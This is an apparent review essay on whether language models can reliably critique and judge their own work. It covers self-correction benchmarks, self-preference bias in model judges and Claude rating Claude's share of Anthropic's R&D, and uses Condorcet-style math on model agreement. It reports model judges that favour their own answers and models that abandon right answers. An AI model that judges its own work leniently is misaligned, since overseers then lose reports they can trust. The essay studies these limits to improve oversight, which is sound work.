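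Self-Refine's largest gain, 22 points, was on GPQA, but it is hard to trust because the first answers were right only 18.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options. Some of the "corrections" may just have put answers into a form that the scoring program could read.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of critique by comparing revision with and without an explicit critique step. The step helped in most settings, and most with a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy on one maths benchmark rose from 55.6% to 58.0%.

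Stav and colleagues studied which kinds of task benefit from self-critique. They tested five models and reported how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, so b and c can be calculated from their results. Their SAT problems ask for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a list of logical conditions. Finding such a combination can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The table uses the multiple-choice versions of both.

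| Task and model | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 0.7% | 58% | 82.9% |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| BBEH, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 23% | 27% | 47.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 77% | 12% | 13.5% |
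| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 52% | 19% | 23.5% |

On SAT problems, the models could tell right answers from wrong ones, and self-critique worked very well. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku abandoned 77% of its right answers. Its second answer was right 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% of the time after a wrong one, so the second pass looks more like another guess than a check. Haiku's accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to lose, but the rise was not statistically significant.

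Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each kind of task in BBEH. Self-critique helped more on tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). It did little or made results worse on tasks that were neither easy to verify nor demanding in their reasoning, such as recommending a film. Ranking research directions seems closer to recommending a film than to solving a SAT problem, though it may need more reasoning.

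The same study includes Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner towards certain words and away from others. Clues vary in quality, but there is no single correct one. After criticising its clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models scored slightly higher after revising. Replacing nearly every answer is a warning sign that can be detected without an answer key.

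Zhang tested 29 models that anyone can download and found less favourable results. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, but the drop was smallest with a neutral wording that told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it.

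Some of Zhang's large gains may have little to do with self-critique. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% for the older Llama 3 8B before any revision. The 17.4% starting score is probably due to how the test collected the answers. Zhang could check only two of the 82 results against complete records, so the counts are only a rough guide.

Stronger models gain less from self-critique. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved only from 84.0% to 85.1%. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model may already correct itself while it reasons. Tie and colleagues give a similar explanation for the small gains they saw in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Neither study covers the most capable models of 2026.

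### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it never starts to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it. The model answers the message in the first case and continues the reply in the second. The errors range from simple ones such as "1 + 1 = 3" to harder ones taken from real attempts at maths problems.

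Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 64.5%. The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was also 64.5%. Two commercial models had smaller but still large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

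These models were capable of fixing many of the errors they left uncorrected. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B answered correctly in 11.7% of cases without the added word and 86.8% with it, slightly above its score with reasoning on.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words that might signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 or more. After further training on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, the blind spot of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

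These results are encouraging, but they have two limits. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the experiment measures how often "Wait" leads a model to fix an error, but not how often it would make a model abandon a right answer. Most of the errors were also planted. Tsui ran a smaller test on errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and failed to use it.

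A simple prompt can get a model to start checking its answer, but missing knowledge is harder to fix. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model's own feedback cannot identify information the model doesn't have. In the invented exercise, the instruction to criticise the list already starts a check, much as "Wait" does. But if Model B doesn't know that hundreds of people now work on interpretability, asking it to look again won't supply that fact.

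### Feedback from outside and trained critics

Outside feedback can supply information the model lacks. A program can run the model's code and report which tests fail, and a search can return a document that contradicts a claim. In CorrectBench, Reflexion raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 7.2 points with tools and lowered it by 11.2 points without them. Tie and colleagues explain that Reflexion's designers meant it to use tools, so the version without them is probably a poor example of unaided critique. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder datasets. With CoVe, which relies on the model's own knowledge, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong. With RARR, which adds a search, it corrected 47.1% of its wrong answers and made 4.5% of its right answers wrong.

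Language models can fail to correct their mistakes even when they get good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini look at the correct answer and explain each mistake without giving the answer away. The model being tested could retry only its wrong answers, up to ten times each, so its accuracy could not fall. On a set of competition maths problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the remaining errors came from failures to act on clear and accurate feedback.

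Newer models can be nearly perfect when the feedback is exact and the task is simple. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts that met precise requirements, such as a certain number of words. A program reported every remaining violation, and the models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did so in only 17.4%. The models also differed in how well they revised. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was at least 42 points higher than the others'.

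Results are more mixed when the requirements are complicated. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use software tools while following several kinds of rules, and gives them detailed feedback when they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its violations, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%. Longer reasoning helped some models but made others worse, possibly because they used it to continue a bad approach.

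Training is the other main way to improve critique. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concludes that self-correction can work with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained models to give the correct final answer when shown a question and a first answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The models became better at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones, which the researchers could rarely achieve by changing the prompt. A method called SCoRe instead trains models to correct themselves over several turns using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Research cited in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* found that a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than the model's own critique did.

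Training of this kind needs many examples with checked answers, which mathematics and programming can supply. The studies that trained models to predict which research idea would win used thousands of past results, but there is no comparable record of which research directions should have come first.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test a critic by planting errors in some answers, leaving others intact, and counting its objections. For example, a model might criticise 100 short arguments, half of which contain a planted error.

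| | Critic objects | Critic accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No error | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The model objects to 40 of the 50 wrong arguments, a hit rate of 80%, and to 15 of the 50 right ones, a false alarm rate of 30%. Both rates are needed, because a critic that objects to everything has a perfect hit rate. If the model changes only the arguments it objected to, it can repair at most 80% of the wrong ones and spoil at most 30% of the right ones.

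An objection is more likely to be justified when errors are common. In the test, 40 of the 55 objections were justified. If in normal use only one argument in ten were wrong, 1,000 arguments would produce 80 justified objections and 270 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the objections would be justified.

A test that contains only damaged answers can't measure false alarms. A test that always pairs a damaged answer with an intact one, as Wang and colleagues did with research proposals, can't measure them either, because the judge has to prefer one of the two. Their judge was also less consistent when the damage was subtle, so the share of planted errors a judge catches indicates only how well it would catch errors about as hard to spot.

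A model may overcome planted errors much more easily than its own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the working of small reasoning models. On GSM8K problems, three models based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their working still led to the wrong one. They rarely corrected the mistake openly.

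When the same three models reached a wrong conclusion in their own working without any interference, their final answers were right in only 7% to 11% of cases. A planted mistake contradicts what the model would otherwise have written, but a natural one often comes from a gap in knowledge that also keeps the model from noticing it. A high detection rate on planted errors is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how often a model will catch its own mistakes.

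### Criticising a priority list

A priority list has no answer key, so nobody can calculate a, b or c for it. A model can also produce a fluent objection to any item's rank. If the list puts scalable oversight first, the model can object that companies already pay for this work because it improves their products. If the list puts oversight last, the model can object that people will need it to check the results of all the other research. Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that the rank is wrong.

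How much an objection should count depends on the ratio

P(objection if the position is wrong) / P(objection if the position is right)

A model that has to criticise every list will object whether the list is good or bad, so its objection doesn't help tell the two apart. A model that is free to accept the list might do better, but it might also be lenient towards its own work.

The author can test this by giving Model B its own list in reverse order, in a new conversation, and asking for criticism. If it objects to the reversed list no more strongly than to the original, its objections are little help in judging the order. If it restores the original order, its preference is consistent, which is a sign of reliability but not of validity. She can also check how often it changes a list, since a model that revises nearly every list may be treating the request for criticism as a request for something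 new.

She could write a short argument for each position in the ranking and plant errors in some of these arguments, for instance by inventing a study, exaggerating a result or counting the same research group twice. The model's hit rate and false alarm rate would then show how well it checks facts in this field. She can't plant a wrong ranking in the same way, because she would have to know the right one.

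The most useful critique would therefore focus on checkable claims. The author could ask the model to list the factual claims behind each item's rank, search for evidence on each claim, and change the order only where a claim is false. If Model B ranked interpretability first because hardly anyone works on it, and a search showed that the field is crowded, the model would have a good reason to move it down. A search couldn't settle how far down, because that depends on how much weight crowding should have against the importance of the problem. Checking the claims about these five directions also wouldn't show whether a sixth should have been on the list.

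## Whether models judge their own work too kindly

Model B criticises lists that it wrote itself. If it favours its own work, it would approve lists that it should change. The same bias could affect a model that ranks research directions it proposed, or a system that both writes hypotheses and judges the matches between them, as Google's Co-Scientist does.

Self-preference means that a model judge rates its own output above what the output's quality warrants. To measure it, researchers show the judge two answers to the same question, one of its own and one from another model, without saying who wrote which. They then compare the verdicts with an independent measure of quality, such as an answer key or human ratings. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as

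bias = (share of pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer) − (share in which its own answer is better)

How often a model prefers its own answer shows little about bias unless we also know how often that answer is better. A strong model that judges itself against a weak one, for example, should nearly always choose itself. A judge that prefers its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs has no bias on this measure if its answer is better in 70 of them, and a bias of 30 percentage points if its answer is better in only 40.

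A bias of zero doesn't make the judge accurate, as this invented example shows.

| | Judge prefers its own answer | Judge prefers the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| The other answer is better | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The judge picks its own answer 70 times, and its answer is better 70 times, but 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Several studies therefore measure how often a judge picks its own answer when the other answer is better. In this example, it does so in 10 of 30 pairs, or 33%.

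### Recognising and favouring one's own text

Benchmark builders had already noticed that models tend to prefer their own text, but later papers usually cite *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) for this finding. In the experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model each summarised 2,000 news articles that came with summaries by people. Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and had to say which was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written.

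All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from a person's but not from another model's. Llama 2's preferences are hard to interpret because it reversed them in 89% of pairs when the two summaries swapped places, a clear sign of position bias.

Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with these preferences, but they could compare the models with each other. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 60% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 55% of the time. If both were judging correctly, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 115%, so at least one model favours its own text. As in Thelwall's comparison of two models, this test doesn't require knowing which summaries are better. In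 the actual experiment, the sums did exceed 100%.

A sum above 100% doesn't explain why the models favour their own summaries. Each may write the kind of summary it rates highly, and might rate a similar one by another writer just as highly. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, and after training on 500 articles both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a version of the models recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

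The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Training hadn't improved the models' summaries, since judges preferred them to the original model's only 46% of the time. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, fit the same trend. When the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the one labeled with their own name, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

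Panickssery and colleagues do not claim to have proved that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. Training a model to identify its own summary might also teach it to choose that summary when asked which one is better.

### Weak judges that look biased

Roytburg and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of the reported bias. When a judge's own answer should lose a comparison, the judge has, by definition, done badly on that question. A model that can't solve a maths problem will probably also struggle to judge solutions to it, whoever wrote them, so some of its votes for its own wrong answers may be little more than guesses.

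To test this, they kept the judge, the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. The effect of authorship is then

P(judge prefers its own inferior answer) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer)

In the invented example, the judge preferred its own inferior answer in 10 of 30 pairs (33%). If it also preferred another model's inferior answer in 9 of 30 (30%), authorship would account for only about 3 of the 33 percentage points.

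Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs in all. These are some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Preference for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | maths | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | multiple-choice exams | 43.2% | +0.9 |
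| Llama 3.3 70B | multiple-choice exams | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | programming | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4 | news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But the average includes judges whose remaining bias was negative, which partly offset the judges that do favour themselves. Some of the larger models kept a substantial bias. The control also changed which models looked worst. In programming, Qwen2.5 72B had seemed one of the least biased judges before the control, but had the largest bias after it.

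On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to prefer an inferior summary if they had written it themselves. This is the opposite of what Panickssery and colleagues claimed in 2024. The result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior, and human readers might have disagreed. Roytburg and colleagues say they don't dispute that self-preference exists.

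Averaged over the paper's 50 combinations of judge and task other than news summaries, a judge had a 39% chance of preferring its own inferior answer and a 34% chance of preferring another model's inferior answer. Removing the authorship effect completely would therefore still leave someone who relies on a model's self-assessment with a judge that is wrong in about a third of these cases. Making the judge reason step by step before it decides, as is commonly suggested, had inconsistent effects and increased the bias of some Qwen models.

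### Authors, outsiders and fresh sessions

A model that favours its own work might also resist good corrections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this on texts that had to meet exact requirements, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program confirmed that each draft broke a requirement and that a proposed edit fixed this without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family judged the same draft and edit in a new conversation.

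Across 85 drafts by four mid-range models, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the good edits and outsiders rejected 20.4%, a gap of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). Defensiveness would produce a positive gap, so these results show no sign of it. Guey and Bougault caution that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

The result is less certain than the interval suggests because it depends on which models served as outsiders. The four models rejected similar shares of edits as authors, from 13.7% to 17.5%, but the outsiders' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. Some outsiders were apparently just strict. If fresh copies of the authors had rejected only 10% of the edits, the authors' 15.3% would have meant that authorship made the models more resistant. The study didn't compare each author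 with a fresh copy of itself, which would have separated the effect of authorship from differences in strictness. It also tested only requirements that a program can check, whereas the order of a priority list is a matter of judgement.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate an action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn.

This suggests a cheap precaution, which is to open a new session and paste the text in as if someone else had written it. The blind spot that Tsui measured for errors in a model's own reply is another reason to do so. But a fresh session is only a partial remedy. The recurring error b in x = v + b + e can be split into two parts:

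b = m + h

Starting a new session removes the extra credit a model gives to text that appears as its own earlier turn, but it doesn't remove the model's mistaken beliefs or its tastes. A model that wrongly believes hardly anyone works on interpretability would still believe it in the new session. In the study by Panickssery and colleagues, models judged the summaries in separate prompts, without the conversation that had produced them, so their preference for their own summaries persisted even in a new session.

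Using a different model as the judge removes more of the problem, because it isn't judging its own text. But it has its own level of strictness, as Guey and Bougault's outside judges did, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

The author in the invented exercise can check for self-preference without knowing which list is right. She could show Models A and B both lists without names and ask which is better, using fresh sessions and trying both orders. If each model prefers its own list, they can't both be right, and she shouldn't count either verdict as support. If both prefer Model A's list, self-preference can't explain Model B's choice.

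### When a model agrees with itself

In the invented exercise, Model C left its list unchanged after criticising it. This could suggest that it applies the same standard when it writes and when it checks, which would at least make it predictable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured this agreement, which they call generator–evaluator consistency, in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Their 3,951 tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

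In each test, a model had to produce something with a required property and then judge whether its output had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of a concept and listed its attributes. When it later checked the example, it denied that the line had all of them. In another test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question.

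Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the researchers adjusted each score for chance:

adjusted consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model that agrees with itself 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The average on the "none of the above" test was only 0.40. The models often failed to choose the answer they had just been asked to make correct.

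Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with errors in medicine. They took model mistakes that physicians had confirmed and measured how often each model repeated the mistakes connected with each medical concept, which gave 440 combinations of model and concept. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, after controlling for their scores on medical exam questions. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake. The p-value was 0.036 after accounting for repeated observations of the same models and concepts.

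The link between consistency and mistakes appears when comparing models, but a model's consistency on a particular concept didn't predict whether it would make mistakes on that concept (the coefficient fell to 0.147, p = 0.66). The evidence therefore comes mainly from differences between ten models, and because the study is observational, it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. OpenAI, which makes four of the ten models, partly funded the study.

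Much of the link also depends on a single test, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. Many of the physicians' examples are similarly incomplete, giving advice that is broadly right but leaves out a warning or a follow-up step. A model that doesn't require completeness when writing probably won't require it when checking. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a general tendency to say yes. A model that approved everything it had written would look very consistent on many of these tests.

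Model C may therefore have left its list unchanged because the list was already good, because the model overlooked the same things in its critique as in its first answer, or for some other reason.

### Claude's rating of Claude's work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

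According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude researched how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

Using a separate judge, like opening a fresh session, is a sensible precaution, but both have the same limit. If Claude tends to misread a certain kind of record, it may do so both as the researcher and as the judge. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

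Research on self-preference doesn't show that the 26% is too high. In those studies, the judge decides which of two answers is better. For the index, a Claude judge decides who did most of the work, and it could underestimate Claude's part as easily as exaggerate it. Leniency also explains the rise since February less well than it explains the level in August. If the same judge rated both months by the same standard, it was strict enough to put less than 1% of the work at AL4 in February.

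Independent raters could measure the error directly. They would rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, including tasks that Claude had put below AL4. The corrected share would be

0.26 × p + 0.74 × q

where p is the share of Claude's "leads" work that the raters would also call "leads", and q is the share of the remaining work that they would move up to that level. If p were 70% and q were 5%, the corrected figure would be about 22%. Checking only the tasks that Claude had labelled "leads" would give 18%, because it would miss the work that Claude had underrated.

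Having several people rate each task would also show how clear the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is. If experienced engineers often disagreed about whether a person had directed a task or only supervised it, the index would depend heavily on who did the rating. Anthropic's staff know the work best, but they have an interest in the result, so at least some of the raters should come from outside.

Automatic logs can provide another check. In a separate study of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic had a model label the purpose of each session and compared the labels with logs. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. For the index, similar logs might show who started a task, how often a person stepped in and how much of the work that person rewrote. Raters could use these logs but would still be needed, because it is much harder to log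 who led the work than whether code changed.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for an assessment released in November, which ETV Bharat covers in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work, but the speed of development doesn't measure the share of tasks that Claude leads. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's many redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

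## What agreement among models proves in theory

A model that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes, so users often ask several models the same question and look for agreement. The mathematical argument for consulting many judges is much older than computers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that choose by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the votes are independent given the truth. This means that if you already know the correct answer, learning how one member voted doesn't help you predict how another will. If the voters are also equally likely to be right, the probability that the group is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

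Suppose three voters are each independently right 60% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. If one voter is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, so the best voter would do better alone.

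The author in the invented exercise has five options instead of two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a version of the jury theorem for this case, in which the option with the most votes wins. Each voter needs only to pick the correct option more often than any particular wrong one. A model that picked the best direction 40% of the time and each of the other four 15% of the time would meet this condition. A large enough group of such models would almost always put the best direction first if their choices were independent.

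### What three matching answers are worth

The theorem gives the probability, before anyone has voted, that a majority will be right. But the author already has three answers and wants to know how much they should change her mind.

Suppose a researcher starts with a 30% probability that direction A is the best, which is odds of 3 to 7. A model names A with probability 0.6 if A is the best and 0.2 if it isn't, so one model naming A multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3. The effect of three models naming A depends on how their answers are related.

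| The three models | Probability that all name A if it is best | Probability that all name A if it is not | Probability that A is best, given that all name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.92 |
| Copies that always give the same answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Trained to name A whatever the truth | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

The author would see the same three answers in every row. Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that the models would be less likely to agree if the claim were false, and the answers alone don't show how likely they would be to agree in that case.

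Even a small chance of copying weakens the evidence from agreement. If there is a 10% chance that the three models are copies and a 90% chance that they are independent, their agreement raises the probability to 0.80 instead of 0.92. If the chance of copying is 50%, the probability rises only to 0.63. False agreement among independent models is so rare (0.008) that even a small chance of copying accounts for most false agreement.

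### The effective number of models

If the models give scores instead of votes, the author can average them. Suppose that n models score a direction, that each model's error has variance σ², and that r is the correlation between any two models' errors. The variance of the average is

(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of models:

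m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and a thousand to just under 2. As the number of models n grows, the equivalent number of independent models m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to a 1965 work by Kish and uses it to show that nine model judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

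The effective number describes the variance of an average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It can also overstate the evidence from a unanimous vote. In the example with a 10% chance of copying, the correlation between votes is 0.1, so three models have an effective number of 2.5. Treating their unanimous vote for A as 2.5 independent votes gives A a probability of 0.87, but the true probability is 0.80. The average correlation also doesn't show which models fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

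Majority votes have a limit of their own. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for models that err when a hidden, normally distributed score crosses a threshold. If each model is right with probability a, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of any two models, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives the error rate of an extremely large panel as

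Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If each model is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.25, no number of additional models can raise the majority's accuracy above about 85%.

None of these formulas accounts for a bias that all the models share. In x = v + b + e, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/m

Adding models can shrink only the second term. A correlation can't reveal b, because it measures how errors vary together around their averages. The models could all make the same mistake and still have r = 0, which gives the largest possible effective number. The mathematical result that justifies averaging assumes each estimate is correct on average, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls suspicious. One possible source of shared bias is the question itself.

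### Jurors who see the same evidence

Voters who never speak to each other can make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person whose hair the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror might reasonably conclude that the person was there.

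Such votes aren't independent given the truth. If you know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes, so the votes are independent only once the evidence is fixed. A juror is competent if she is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would.

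As such a jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, but the probability that the majority is correct approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. In some earlier models, jurors influenced each other or followed schools of thought. Those models usually kept Condorcet's conclusion that a large enough jury is almost certainly right, as long as the correlations weren't too high. The correlations changed how quickly the jury approached certainty, while shared evidence limits how reliable the jury can become, however large it is.

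For language models, the shared evidence would be the literature. Suppose again that A has a 30% chance of being best. A perfect reader of the literature would name A with probability 0.8 if A is best and 0.2 if it isn't, and each model reaches the same conclusion as the perfect reader 90% of the time. One model naming A raises its probability to 55%, and three raise it to 63.0%. A million models, all naming A, would raise it to 63.2%, which is what the perfect reader alone would justify:

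3/7 × 0.8/0.2 = 12/7, or 63.2%

The third model still helps check whether the first two read the literature correctly, but beyond that there is almost nothing to gain. Dietrich and List draw a similar conclusion for courts. If the evidence can't justify more than, say, 90% confidence in a defendant's guilt, and a conviction requires 95%, even a unanimous jury of ten million isn't enough to justify convicting.

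Real models fit this picture only roughly, since their training texts differ somewhat and their developers train them differently. Still, the two conditions of the jury theorem are hard to meet together. The votes are independent only if we hold fixed every influence the voters share, including any misleading evidence. But voters who have seen misleading evidence are usually wrong, which breaks the condition that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a theorem that avoids this problem by requiring only that voters face helpful circumstances at least as often as equally misleading ones. Under this theorem, larger groups are still more reliable, so consulting more models can help, but the group's reliability levels off below 100%.

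### Whether varied evidence is stronger

If shared evidence limits what agreement can prove, an obvious remedy is to look for agreement between different kinds of evidence. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result "robust" when several independent methods lead to it. Philosophers of confirmation have examined a related claim, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal.

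The thesis has exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, consider instruments that are either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or useless, in which case they give a positive reading at random with probability a. Suppose that r and a are both 0.2. Two positive readings from one instrument multiply the odds of the tested claim by 7.25, while one positive reading from each of two instruments multiplies them by only 5.06. A useless instrument would rarely give two positive readings in a row, so the repetition is evidence that this one works. Using two instruments is better only if

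2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

This probably doesn't justify asking one model the same question many times, because a model with little information about research priorities is more likely to repeat one answer than to choose at random. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated more than 90% of their verdicts, whether or not those verdicts were right.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treats unreliable sources as systematically biased instead of random. With the same numbers, a positive answer from one source multiplies the odds by 2.25, and repeating the question adds nothing because a biased source would give the same answer again. Positive answers from two independent sources still multiply the odds by 5.06, so varied evidence is now stronger than repeated evidence. Claveau found that exceptions to the thesis return when sources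 are partly independent, as language models probably are.

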